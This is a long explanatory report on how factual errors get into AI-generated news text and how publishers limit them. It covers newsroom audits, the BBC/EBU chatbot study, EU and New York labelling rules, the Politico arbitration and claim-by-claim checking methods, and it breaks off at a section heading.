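# Limiting factual errors in AI-generated text before it is published

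## Published AI text and how false statements get into it

A language model is a program that writes by predicting, one fragment at a time, what text is likely to come next. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, news sites, search engines, phone makers and app developers have begun publishing text from such models, sometimes without an editor reading it first. Some of that text is false, and the false parts read as smoothly as the rest. Publishers try to catch errors before publication with automatic filters that score a draft, human review (reading by a person who can change or stop the text) and fact-checks, which test each statement against evidence outside the draft, such as a document, a recording or the person quoted. They have to publicly correct any errors that these checks miss.

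The products differ mainly in what the model works from. To write a full article, it may have a press release, a reporter's notes, a table of football results or only a one-line instruction. For a summary above an article, it works from that article. It also works from an existing text when a publisher wants a staff story made shorter, simpler or more like the style of a sister title. Phone software condenses several notifications into a line or two, and the phone maker's model writes the wording even when the news came from somebody else. Search engines compose answers, such as Google's AI Overviews, from pages they have retrieved. In personalised audio, a synthetic voice reads a script that a model has put together for one listener, so quite possibly no editor has heard it.

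### How common it is

Readers see some of these products every week. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports the main figures from the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), a survey in nine countries. In the week before the survey, 57% of respondents had seen AI-generated answers or summaries in a search engine, 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news, and 24% had seen a label saying that AI had helped make something. Comparable figures for notifications and personalised audio are hard to find. The question about labels also doesn't capture unlabelled AI material, and nearly all the AI material in American newspapers seems to be unlabelled.

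In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) audited 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers put online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. They used Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% a mixture of human and machine writing, for a total of 9.1%. The researchers then checked 200 of the flagged articles by hand, each from a different newspaper, and found a disclosure of AI use in seven. They could find no public AI policy for 186 of the 200 newspapers.

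AI use varied widely. Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles in newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% in smaller ones. The share was 8% for articles in English and 31% for those in other languages, mostly Spanish. At Advance Publications, a large chain, Pangram flagged 81% of weather stories. Among stories that ran in more than one place, it labelled 3.1% of the exact copies and 14.3% of the reworded ones AI-generated. The 14.3% is about the closest available figure to a count of machine-rewritten stories.

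The detector, Pangram, seems to mislabel human writing only rarely. It flagged five of 5,029 opinion pieces from before ChatGPT's release. Its positive labels are somewhat less reliable. When the researchers ran a second detector on 500 articles that Pangram had labeled AI-generated, it gave 392 of them the same label. They attribute the gap mostly to how each program treats mixed text. Pangram's maker also employs at least one of the researchers. *Echoes of Automation* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the broad picture some separate support. It took a majority vote of three detectors on more than 40,000 articles from 2020 to 2024, and found that the share of wholly AI-written opinion pieces at local outlets had grown about tenfold after ChatGPT's release.

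The flagged articles were also less accurate than the others. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles labeled AI-generated and 100 labeled human-written, and found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the AI-labeled articles and 5 of the human-labeled ones. Limited editing may explain part of the gap, since small newspapers with few editors supply a larger share of the AI text. But all of these articles had been published, so the errors remained after whatever checking the newspapers did.

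### Hallucination, faithfulness and factuality

Researchers use "hallucination" loosely. *Hallucinations in LLMs*, a survey by Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), applies the term to content that is factually wrong, that contradicts itself or that a model has made up without reliable grounds. For a publisher, the useful definition is a statement by a language model that is false or that its source material does not support. This definition combines two standards: *faithfulness*, which is a text's agreement with its source material, and *factuality*, which is its agreement with the world, whatever the source material says.

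An invented example shows how they can differ. The council of a town named Harwick issues a press release saying that councillors voted 6–3 on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane swimming pool in September because repairs would cost £1.4 million. The press officer mistyped the cost, which is £2.4 million in the engineer's report. A model uses the release to write: "Harwick council voted 6–3 on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane pool in December. Repairs would cost £1.4 million. The pool opened in 1974."

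| In the draft | In the press release | In reality | Faithful? | Factual? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes in December | September | September | No | No |
| Opened in 1974 | No date | 1971 | No | No |
| Repairs cost £1.4 million | £1.4 million | £2.4 million | Yes | No |

A person or a decent program can catch "December" by comparing the draft with the press release. For "1974", the comparison shows only that the release gives no opening date, not whether the date is right, so somebody has to look it up or cut the sentence. If the pool had opened in 1974, the sentence would be factual but still unfaithful, and it would still count as a hallucination because the model had no basis for it in its source. No comparison with the release can catch the wrong repair cost, because the release contains the same mistake. Only checking the engineer's report or calling the engineer will reveal it.

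Additions like "1974" appear to be much more common than contradictions like "December", at least in summaries. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles, written by the AI features of Chrome, Edge and Comet, and had a language model compare them with the articles sentence by sentence. In the average summary, 82.8% of sentences had support in the article, 2.5% contradicted it, and 14.7% contained something that the article neither confirmed nor ruled out. When the researchers read 90 summaries themselves, they found little outright fabrication; most of the problems were loose rewording and added background. They call their measure factual accuracy, but in the terms used here it is faithfulness, because a summary that repeats an article's mistake scores as supported.

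### From source to correction

Checks work on *claims*, which are single statements that can each be tested separately as true or false. The three sentences about the pool contain at least five claims: the vote, the day, the closing date, the cost and the opening year. An error can enter each one at several points before it reaches the reader.

The first place errors can enter is the source material, before the model writes anything. The mistyped repair cost is one example, and outdated material is another. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters found many cases of outdated sources for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a BBC and European Broadcasting Union (EBU) study of how chatbots answer questions about the news. In 2025, Microsoft's Copilot answered a question about bird flu by reporting that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. Google's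 Gemini used a satirical radio segment as a source on whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Source material can also contain AI-written text. Russell and colleagues found an article, apparently by a human reporter, that contained an AI-written quotation someone had probably supplied to the newspaper.

The model adds errors of its own when it writes the draft. Some are wrong numbers. One newspaper article in the audit said 52% of American women were on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, when the figure is 19%. The model may also confuse people. ChatGPT attributed a remark by Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister, to Volodymyr Zelensky, although the page it cited had the right name, and a rewrite of a staff story can merge two people into one. Invented quotations are probably the most embarrassing errors for a newsroom. Asked about a strike by refuse collectors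 in Birmingham, the search assistant Perplexity gave three faulty quotations. No one could find a source for two of them, which were credited to the union and the city council, and the third reworded what the union leader said. Models can also attribute an opinion to the outlet that reported it. Gemini presented an economist's opinion of the chip maker Nvidia as the view of VRT, the Belgian broadcaster that had quoted him. Other errors are outdated facts. In late May 2025, a month after Pope Francis died, three of the four assistants in the study named him as the current pope in at least one answer, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death.

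The draft may then go through a *filter*, an automatic step that scores a text or its claims and passes, changes or blocks them. Four terms describe how well a filter works. For example, suppose ten drafts contain 200 claims in total, 10 of them false, and the filter flags 12 claims, 8 of which are false.

- *Recall* is the share of all false claims that the check flags: 8 out of 10, or 80%.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged claims that are in fact false: 8 out of 12, or 67%.
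- A *false alarm* is a true claim that the check flags as false or unsupported. There are four here, and each costs somebody time.
- An *escaped error* is a false claim that passes every check and reaches readers. The filter has missed two false claims. If an editor finds one of them, the other escapes.

One escaped error in 200 claims still leaves a false statement in one of the ten articles. A filter that edits drafts can also do damage. If a draft reads "Campaigners say the council hid the survey" and the filter cuts "Campaigners say", the publisher is now making the accusation itself.

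Editors can do the same when they cut for length. They also write headlines, which contain claims of their own, such as "Harwick pool shuts" when the closure is months away. Errors can also arise after publication. If the council reverses its vote on Thursday, Tuesday's item becomes false. By then, other sites may have copied it, a search engine may have used it in an answer, and a phone may have summarized it in six words. To correct the item, the publisher has to learn of the error, change the page, and get the correction to the people who saw the old version and the sites and services that reused it. Changing the page is the easiest step, but a listener who heard the wrong closing date in the car will probably not hear the right one.

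### The BBC and EBU study

The much-quoted error figures from the BBC and EBU study come from chatbots that answer readers directly, with no editor in between. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions were based on real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers, without knowing which assistant had written them, on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising (adding value judgements that are not in the source). An accuracy issue counted as "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader.

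They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Sourcing issues were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini raised the overall rate considerably, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing, compared with roughly a third for the other three assistants combined. All four had similar rates of significant accuracy issues, between 18% and 22%. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with it.

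The 45% figure includes sourcing failures, such as a missing link or a link to the wrong page, even when the answer itself is true. The 20% figure for accuracy is closer to the share of chatbot answers that were false. The 45% figure is a poor estimate of the error rate of a publisher's own reviewed product, because the assistants had to find their own material on the open web, whereas a tool that summarises an article is given the article. Also, no filter or editor at a news organisation checked the assistants' answers before readers saw them.

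The study also tested older models. The free version of ChatGPT then ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already replaced by the time the study came out. The BBC had run an earlier, smaller round with answers from December 2024, and on its portion of the data, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. That decline is a rough estimate, because the comparison rests on a few hundred answers and the first round used paid versions of some of the assistants.

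These findings suggest that a publisher's reviewed text should do better, but there are reasons for caution. The organisers had to settle their questions well in advance, which kept out most breaking news, and the assistants did worst on fast-moving stories. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A news site may summarise fast-moving stories every day. The 41 faulty articles in the newspaper audit also came from publishers, which presumably had editors.

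Xia and colleagues present their browser results as better than earlier audits would suggest, but most of the apparent gap arises because their 2.5% is a share of sentences and the earlier 20% is a share of whole answers. The summaries they read by hand ran to about ten sentences each. If contradictions fell at random, at 2.5% per sentence, about 22% of ten-sentence summaries would contain at least one. Errors probably cluster, which would lower that figure, and many of the contradictions may be too small to mislead anyone.

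A 2026 repeat of the study would help, but there doesn't seem to be one. When the study came out, the EBU (2025) said that it and its members were looking for ways to continue the research "on a rolling basis". In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a report on the union's appeal at a UN side event in Geneva, still gave the October 2025 figures. The delay is understandable, because some of the journalists needed several hours to check a single answer.

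The closest thing to a successor, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), avoids that labour by using multiple-choice questions. Researchers drew 2,100 questions from the reporting of six regional BBC services between 9 and 22 February 2026 and put them to six newer chatbots, usually within a day of publication. A computer can mark the answers overnight, so the test is much easier to repeat. But the chatbots only have to pick one of five options, not write a sentence, so the test can't detect an invented quotation or a lost attribution.

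## Deciding which text a person must review before publication

A publisher first has to decide which AI drafts a person will review before publication. An editor can review all of them, some or none. A publisher with several AI products will probably want a different policy for each, because a wrong name in a crime story does far more damage than a wrong attendance figure in a match report.

An editor who reviews only some drafts can read those flagged by a rule or a filter, such as every draft that names a private person, or can read a random sample. Flagging can stop errors if it picks the right drafts, while random sampling is mostly a way to measure how common errors are. Suppose a site publishes 1,000 match reports a week, 40 of them contain a false claim, and an editor reads 50 at random before they go out. On average, the sample will include two of the faulty reports, and the other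 38 will reach readers. The sample also gives the publisher a rough estimate of how often its reports are wrong, but even if all 50 are clean, the true share of faulty reports could plausibly be as high as 6%. Random sampling therefore suits text that the publisher would be content to publish unread, and is a poor substitute for review when a single error could do serious harm.

### Choosing a level of review

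The most important factor is who would be harmed if the text were wrong, and how badly. The second is whether the publisher can correct or withdraw the text. An editor can fix a web page in a minute, but nobody can recall a phone alert that 200,000 people have read, or undo a share trade that someone made because of the alert. Poor source material also raises the risk. A league's official data feed rarely has the score wrong, but a police press release gives one side's account of something that officers may still be investigating, and a model that searches the open web may rely on an outdated page.

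Volume and deadline affect how hard it is to review a text, not how much it needs review. A tight deadline is a poor reason to skip review, because it often means that the story is still developing, and the chatbots in the BBC and EBU study did worst on developing stories. If a text could do serious harm and nobody has time to read it, the publisher can hold it for an hour, have a reporter write two plain sentences instead, or drop it.

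The last consideration is whether each person gets a different text. If an app writes a separate morning briefing for each of 50,000 listeners, no newsroom can read them all, but editors can still review the parts. They might approve 40 short news items and let the software choose which ones each listener hears, and in what order. If the model also rewords the items for each listener, nobody will have read the final wording before it goes out.

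The table applies these considerations to three common kinds of item.

| | Crime story | Earnings brief | Sports recap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if wrong | Severe, to a named person | Financial, and sometimes large | Usually slight |
| Can the publisher withdraw it? | Partly; copies and search results linger | Hardly, once traders have acted | Usually |
| Volume | Low to moderate | High in results season | Very high |
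| Deadline | Minutes to hours | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to hours |
| Source material | Police release, court record | Company's own filing, in tables | Data feed |
| Different text for each reader? | No | Usually not | Sometimes, for fans of each team |
| Suggested review | Every item | Flagged items, plus all explanation | Flagged items and a random sample |

Crime stories need full review even when they are two sentences long. For example, a police release might read "Officers have arrested a 34-year-old Harwick man on suspicion of burglary", and the model might write "Police have arrested a Harwick burglar, 34". The age, the town and the arrest all match the release, so a program that compares names and numbers would pass the draft. But the draft presents the man as guilty when no one has charged him.

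The earnings brief is a harder case. A program can compare every number in the draft with the tables the company publishes, but an error would do harm before anyone could correct it. A sensible compromise is to publish the figures first, in fixed wording filled in from the filing, after an automatic check. An editor should review this text before publication if a result looks odd, such as a profit that has become a loss or a figure that has changed a thousandfold, which may mean that the software has confused millions with billions. Any sentence about why profits fell should also wait for an editor, because the model may have supplied the explanation itself.

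A sports recap can usually be published without human review if it reports only the goals, cards and substitutions in the data feed. Some recaps are much riskier because they accuse a named player of misconduct, such as spitting at an opponent, or name children who played in a youth match. Publishers should therefore choose which drafts to review by their content as well as by the desk they come from. Holding every recap that mentions misconduct, serious injury or a player under 18 would delay only a small share of recaps.

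These routes are matters of judgement, and a publisher with a long record of accurate earnings briefs could reasonably relax the second. However, the law limits publishers' choices.

### The European Union's rule: review it or label it

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act has required organisations to label text that an AI system has generated or altered if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Text is exempt if it has had human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for its publication. A publisher can therefore comply by labelling an article that nobody has reviewed, but the label does not protect the publisher from a libel claim if the article is false.

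A breach can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's briefing *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026). The firm interprets the rules as applying to American companies whose AI text is available to EU audiences. The rules also cover text generated before 2 August if it is published on or after that date.

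The European Commission (2026), the EU's executive, explained the terms in guidelines published on 20 July. These are not binding, but national authorities will rely on them. The Commission interprets "public interest" broadly, to include politics, public services, policing and the courts, public health, consumer safety, and any economic or cultural development that people might debate. One of its examples is an AI summary of a human-written newspaper article about a town council's decision, so a summary of the Harwick pool story would need a review or a label. The crime story clearly falls under the rule too. The earnings brief almost certainly does, since the Commission lists company reports containing investor information. A routine sports recap probably doesn't, although one about a doping ban might.

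Text counts as "published" only if a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, whether or not it is behind a paywall. The Commission excludes from the rule a news summary that a chatbot wrote for one user and that only that user can see. This leaves a considerable gap, because editors are least able to review text written for one reader, and Article 50(4) may not require a label on it. A separate part of Article 50 does require chatbots to disclose that they are machines.

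#### What counts as review

The Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of a text's substance by at least one person with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. It says that fact-checking the content "is a minimum requirement". Editorial control means that a responsible editor or editorial body can approve, change or reject the text on grounds of substance, and does so in practice. This includes checking facts and whether sources are trustworthy.

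Several common practices fail this test: checking spelling and grammar, having an editorial policy, running an automatic review, and approving text quickly without engaging with its content. For example, the Commission says AI-written articles need a label if a second AI system edits them and a person then skims them for grammar.

Text checked only by a filter can't qualify for the labelling exception, however accurate the filter is, because the Commission excludes automated review. With random sampling, only the items that someone read can qualify. A publisher that reviews only flagged drafts must therefore label the unflagged ones whenever they concern a matter of public interest.

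The exception no longer applies if an AI system makes substantive changes after an editor has signed off a text, and publishers could easily overlook this. For example, if an editor approves a 600-word article and the publishing software then generates three bullet points to go above it, the approval doesn't cover the bullet points. Someone has to review them, or the site has to label them. A version that a model has shortened for an app also needs a review or a label.

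The second condition, editorial responsibility, means that a person or organisation holds final legal responsibility for publication. The Commission expects publishers to list the identity and contact details of that person or organisation, or of the responsible function, somewhere easy to find, such as a website's legal information page.

#### Media organisations and everyone else

News publishers and broadcasters can rely on their existing editorial processes and standards, because the Commission allows this for "media service providers" as the European Media Freedom Act defines them. Other organisations may have to build a process first. The reviewer has to know the subject in each of the Commission's examples, which include sustainability reports that a listed company's compliance staff have reviewed, public safety warnings that an official has approved, and a research centre's blog that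 has gone through internal peer review.

The voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in June 2026 follows the same division. Signatories to its section on publishing commit to having suitable policies for review before publication and to ensuring that someone holds editorial responsibility, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a notice in the European media-law bulletin IRIS Legal Observations. Media service providers that sign may again use their existing procedures. For text that needs a label, the Commission offers an optional icon in three variants.

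The code is probably most useful to organisations with no editorial tradition, because it gives them a recognised way to show compliance. But as Faegre Drinker notes, signing it isn't a safe harbour, and national authorities can still investigate signatories. Organisations that don't sign have to show compliance some other way. The Commission expects them to compare their own measures with the code's and warns that they may get more requests for information.

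It is unclear whether some newspapers' existing checks on short items are enough. The Commission requires fact-checking at a minimum, but it adds that its definition leaves existing media procedures unchanged. At some newspapers, the procedure for a short item is a quick read by one sub-editor, who checks nothing outside the draft. A newspaper could argue that this is its established process. An authority could answer that a cursory read is inadequate no matter who does it, and the Commission's list of failures makes no exception for newspapers. The authority's argument seems stronger, but the rule is only four months old, and publishers would be unwise to count on either interpretation.

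### New York's FAIR News Act

In June 2026 the New York legislature passed the New York Fundamental Artificial Intelligence Requirements in News Act, or FAIR News Act, by 53–7 in the Senate and 130–1 in the Assembly (The Post-Journal, *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature*, 2026). Accounts conflict on whether the bill requires human review. The local news site Hoodline (2026) still described a duty of human review in June, and the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2025) summarises an earlier version that required human review and approval. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* describes a final bill that requires only labels.

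The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), as passed, does not require human review. It requires a conspicuous notice at the top of any news content that generative AI "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created", or a spoken notice at the start of audio. "News" includes weather, traffic, sport and entertainment, so the act would cover a sports recap that the European rule probably does not. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation and to impose a penalty of $1,000 for the first offence and $5,000 for each later one.

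The bill's history explains the confusion. The original version, introduced in 2025, had sections on disclosure to news workers, workplace protections and "oversight of artificial intelligence systems". Each chamber then amended the bill separately. The legislature's pages for *Senate Bill S8451B* (2025) and *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025) show that the Senate removed the oversight section in its version A, while the Assembly kept it in its own version A. Version B, which both chambers passed, does not include it. Anyone who read the Assembly's version A, or the sponsors' announcement of it in February 2026, would have had the wrong idea of the final bill.

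The European exception depends on checking, but the New York bill exempts content from labelling if it is eligible for copyright registration, which in the United States depends on human authorship. Authorship is a poor guide to accuracy. Two editors might start with the same AI draft. One spends an hour verifying every claim, finds them all true and changes nothing. The other rewrites most of the sentences for style and checks none of the facts. The second editor's version has the better claim to copyright, and so to being published without a label, although readers have more reason to trust the first.

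Supporters of the FAIR News Act say readers deserve to know when a machine wrote their news. Senator Patricia Fahy, a sponsor, presented the bill as a way to protect public trust, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). The bill's opening findings cite false content, plagiarism and the state's interest in preserving "human news work". The transparency argument has some force, since Russell and colleagues found that American newspapers rarely disclose their use of AI.

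Critics object to the bill's wording and to the idea itself. Spence Purnell of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out in *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) that the bill never defines "substantially", so an editor can't tell whether a machine translation or a summary qualifies. He argues that the copyright exemption would force newsrooms to decide an unsettled question of federal law for every article. He expects them to label everything defensively or give up AI, and thinks small outlets would suffer most because they can't afford compliance staff. He also argues that the First Amendment bars the state from interfering in editorial decisions, an objection that New York's publishers and broadcasters share.

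The points about wording are strong. The warning about small newsrooms is more speculative, since a notice at the top of a page costs very little if a publisher is willing to use one. The bill would do little directly to improve accuracy. A label may make readers more cautious, but it doesn't find false statements or stop them from being published.

On 4 November, the FAIR News Act was among 388 bills awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision, according to *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026), a statement from NYPIRG, a New York public-interest group. Later that month she acted on a batch of 61 bills and vetoed 21, as Clark (2026) reports in *Full list*. By early December there seemed to be no public report that she had signed or vetoed the Act.

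In November, Hochul vetoed a separate bill that would have required generative AI systems to warn users that their output may be inaccurate. Its sponsors introduced it after Meta's chatbot generated false sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including the sponsors themselves (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Hochul called the bill "inflexible" and said it might be unconstitutional because it also covered artistic work. That constitutional objection applies less to the FAIR News Act, which covers only news media, but a law about the press raises its own free-speech problems. The veto is therefore weak evidence of what she will do with the FAIR News Act.

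If she signs the act, it takes effect 60 days later, possibly in a different form. Clark notes that Hochul approved at least five bills in the November batch in exchange for lawmakers agreeing to change them next year.

### The Politico arbitration

American journalists have had more success securing human review through their employment contracts. In the leading case, the PEN Guild, the union for journalists at the political news company Politico and its sister title E&E News, won against Politico. Most of the published detail comes from the union, so the descriptions of the errors give only its side.

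Members of Politico's union ratified their first contract in 2024. It requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI it uses in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

According to PEN Guild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), Live Summaries, one of the two tools in dispute, produced running coverage of the 2024 Democratic National Convention and that year's vice-presidential debate. Politico posted the summaries near the top of its homepage, outside its normal publishing system, and nobody edited them. They contained factual errors, lacked context and broke house style rules, and the company did not correct them. By the criteria above, the summaries were close to the worst candidate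 for publication without review, because they covered fast-moving political events, appeared in a prominent position and had no one assigned to fix mistakes.

The second tool, Capitol AI Report-Builder, was for subscribers to Politico Pro, the company's paid policy service. It generated reports of about 500 words, with headlines and citations to journalists' bylined work. No editor reviewed the reports either. The arbitrator found that they contained "glaring errors" and misinterpretations that would not have met newsroom standards.

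The union filed its first grievances in August 2024, the month of the convention. It argued that Politico had skipped the notice, bargaining and oversight that the contract required. It also argued that bad AI text harms the journalists, because their reputations depend on what appears under Politico's name.

Management mainly argued that newsroom standards did not apply to the Report-Builder because the tool was not part of the newsroom. This argument has some merit. The clause on oversight covers AI used in newsgathering, and a program that assembles a report from published articles is arguably doing something else. A subscriber ordered each report, much as a customer runs a database search, and editors could not have read every report in advance without changing the product completely.

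Readers don't see which department produced a report. These reports carried Politico's brand and cited its reporters by name, and subscribers were paying for Politico's reliability. A publisher's promise of human oversight would mean little if it could avoid its own standards by giving a product to another department. The difficulty of reviewing every report is a reason to limit what such a tool may write, or to tell subscribers plainly that no editor has checked its output.

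The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025, finding that Politico had broken the contract in its use of both tools by failing to give notice, bargain or provide human oversight. He accepted that AI is the better choice if speed matters more than accuracy. But if accuracy and accountability are the baseline, he wrote, AI "as used in these instances, cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

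The words "as used in these instances" limit the finding. Politico published both tools' output without review, so the case isn't evidence of how well AI drafts do after an editor checks them. The ruling also interprets a single contract and doesn't bind other employers, though the union calls it an important precedent and other unions will surely cite it.

After months of negotiation, the company agreed in 2026 to shut down the Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to PEN Guild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. Adding editors was the obvious alternative, at least for Live Summaries, since someone could have read a few updates per hour before publication. For the Report-Builder, an editor would probably have had to review every order.

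### When a duty to review produces only a signature

One objection to requiring review is that people will sign without reading, as an editor with hundreds of drafts might. Under Article 50(4), this would leave readers worse off than if there were no exception for reviewed text, because a publisher with a false record of review could leave off the label that an unread article would ordinarily carry.

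Publishers have an incentive to approve text without checking it, because approval takes a few seconds and a fact-check may take more time than the model saved. They also seem reluctant to label AI-generated text, at least where no law requires it. A regulator can't tell what an editor did from the editor's name alone.

The Commission explicitly rules out cursory approval. Requiring someone to hold editorial responsibility may also help, because a person or company that answers for an article has a reason to care whether it is true. The weakness is that the Commission's explanation of human review covers what a reviewer must do but not what record would show that they did it.

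Two measures can help show whether an editor is approving drafts without checking them: the average time spent on each draft and the share of drafts the editor changes or stops. An editor who approves 240 drafts in an eight-hour shift spends an average of two minutes on each. If a draft contains ten claims, that leaves 12 seconds per claim, which is too little time to open a source document. An editor who has approved several hundred drafts without changing one is probably not checking them, even though drafts from newer models that work from good source material should contain fewer errors than the published articles that Russell and colleagues checked. A publisher can look at both measures without buying anything, and an authority could ask for them.

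There doesn't seem to be a study of whether legal duties of review lead to real checking, and Article 50(4) is too new to have produced much evidence. The Politico case offers some evidence, though it involved a contract rather than a statute. The written promise of human oversight did not produce any oversight by itself. Journalists who could recognise the errors had to enforce it, using their right to bring a grievance. This suggests that a duty works better when people close to the text can complain about a breach. Readers of an unlabelled article usually can't, because they don't know that a model wrote it.

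The objection therefore seems right about how a duty to review can fail, but it is a weak argument for having no duty. Without one, publishers would face the same pressure to skip the work, and nobody would be accountable for it. The objection better supports keeping a short record with each approval of which claims the editor checked and against what. A newsroom without time for that can keep the label disclosing that the text is AI-generated, as Article 50(4) allows.

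## Checking a draft automatically against its sources

Most automatic filters for AI-written text test faithfulness by splitting a draft into claims and comparing each one with the source material. Newer models have not removed the need for this. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a leaderboard from the software company Vectara that measures how often models hallucinate when summarising a given document. In October 2026, the newest models from four leading developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) had rates from 6.5% to 19.2%. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, had a lower rate of 5.6%.

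The comparison tests for *entailment*, which means that if the source passage is true, the claim must be true too. "The council voted 6–3 to close the pool" entails "Most councillors who voted wanted the pool closed", but not "The council leader voted to close the pool", even if the leader did.

The usual procedure goes back to FActScore (Min et al., 2023), which split biographies written by ChatGPT into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and measured the share supported by a source. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) lists more than half a dozen successors, most of which changed how the text is split or how much context each claim keeps.

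### Checking a three-sentence summary

Suppose a local news site has a staff-written article about the Harwick pool, and a model writes a summary to go above it. The article includes these three sentences:

- Harwick council voted 6–3 on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane pool in September.
- The pool will stay open if a charity takes over the lease by 30 June.
- Repairs would cost £1.4 million, according to the council.

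The model's summary reads: "Harwick council voted 6–3 on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane pool in December. It will stay open if a charity takes over the lease by 30 June. Repairs would cost £1.4 million."

#### Splitting the draft

A language model usually does the splitting. It might turn the summary into five claims:

1. Harwick council voted 6–3 on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane pool.
2. The pool will close in December.
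3. It will stay open.
4. A charity will take over the lease by 30 June.
5. Repairs would cost £1.4 million.

Splitting the sentence has made the third and fourth claims misleading. According to the summary, the pool will stay open if a charity takes it over, but the separate claims present both events as certain. The article supports neither claim on its own, so the filter will raise two false alarms about an accurate sentence.

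Splitting can also hide an error. Suppose the draft says that the council voted to close the pool because visits had fallen, but the article reports the vote and the fall without connecting them. If the splitter separates the vote and the fall into two claims, both pass, and the check misses the invented explanation.

Liu and colleagues give the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." A tool that splits text into the smallest possible claims will produce "France has a population of 64.5 million", which omits the date and the exclusion of overseas departments. Keeping the whole sentence as one claim preserves the meaning, but a single wrong year makes the entire claim fail, and an editor can't see which part is wrong. Their method, TriQua, keeps a core statement and attaches the date, place or condition as separate labelled parts, so it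 can reject a date such as "in December" and accept the rest of a claim.

The measured improvement is small. On ChatGPT's biographies, TriQua's scores correlated with human ones at 0.89 to 0.91, where 1 would be perfect agreement. An older method that splits text into bare three-part facts did about as well with four of the five models tested. But biographies contain few conditions like the one about the charity, so the test may understate how much the extra labels help with news.

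#### Restoring the context

The claim "It will stay open" also can't be checked without knowing what "it" refers to. *CREDENCE* (2026) shows a simple repair. A program detects that the subject of "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921" is a pronoun and replaces it with "Albert Einstein" from the previous sentence. In the pool summary, the repair has to insert "the Mill Lane pool" and not "the council", or the filter will check a claim that isn't in the draft.

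The order of these two steps can vary. The method in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) first selects the sentences that can be checked, then restores their context, works out how their parts relate, and splits them. Working out the relations before splitting should make it easier to keep a claim together with its "if" condition. When the method can't restore a sentence's context, it can return "Cannot be decontextualized". A publisher should treat such a sentence as unchecked, because if a filter silently skips it, the sentence will seem to have passed.

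#### Finding the passage and scoring the claim

A checker can read the whole of a short article for every claim. In a 200-page report, it has to search for the passages most similar to the claim, and if it misses the right one, a true claim looks unsupported. Small changes of wording can cause it to miss. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026), a study of a medical assistant for midwives in Zanzibar, describes two questions about the same patient, one mentioning "severe nausea" and the other "hyperemesis gravidarum", a medical term for severe nausea and vomiting in pregnancy. Only the first retrieved the passage that named suitable drugs. The assistant was searching for material to write an answer from, but a checker that searches the same way could miss a passage that words the claim differently.

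The scorer then judges the claim only against the source. *ThinknCheck* (2026) prompts a model to reason briefly and then answer yes or no to whether the document entails the claim, "only using the facts in the document". Other scorers give separate probabilities that the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. This is more helpful to an editor, who can then tell a contradiction such as "December" from a detail that is not in the article.

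With the context restored and the condition kept whole, the summary has four claims. The scores here are invented.

| Claim | Article | Support score |
|---|---|---|
| Harwick council voted 6–3 on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane pool | Same | 0.97 |
| The Mill Lane pool will close in December | September | 0.03 |
| The Mill Lane pool will stay open if a charity takes over its lease by 30 June | Same | 0.94 |
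| Repairs to the Mill Lane pool would cost £1.4 million | Same | 0.95 |

#### Combining the scores

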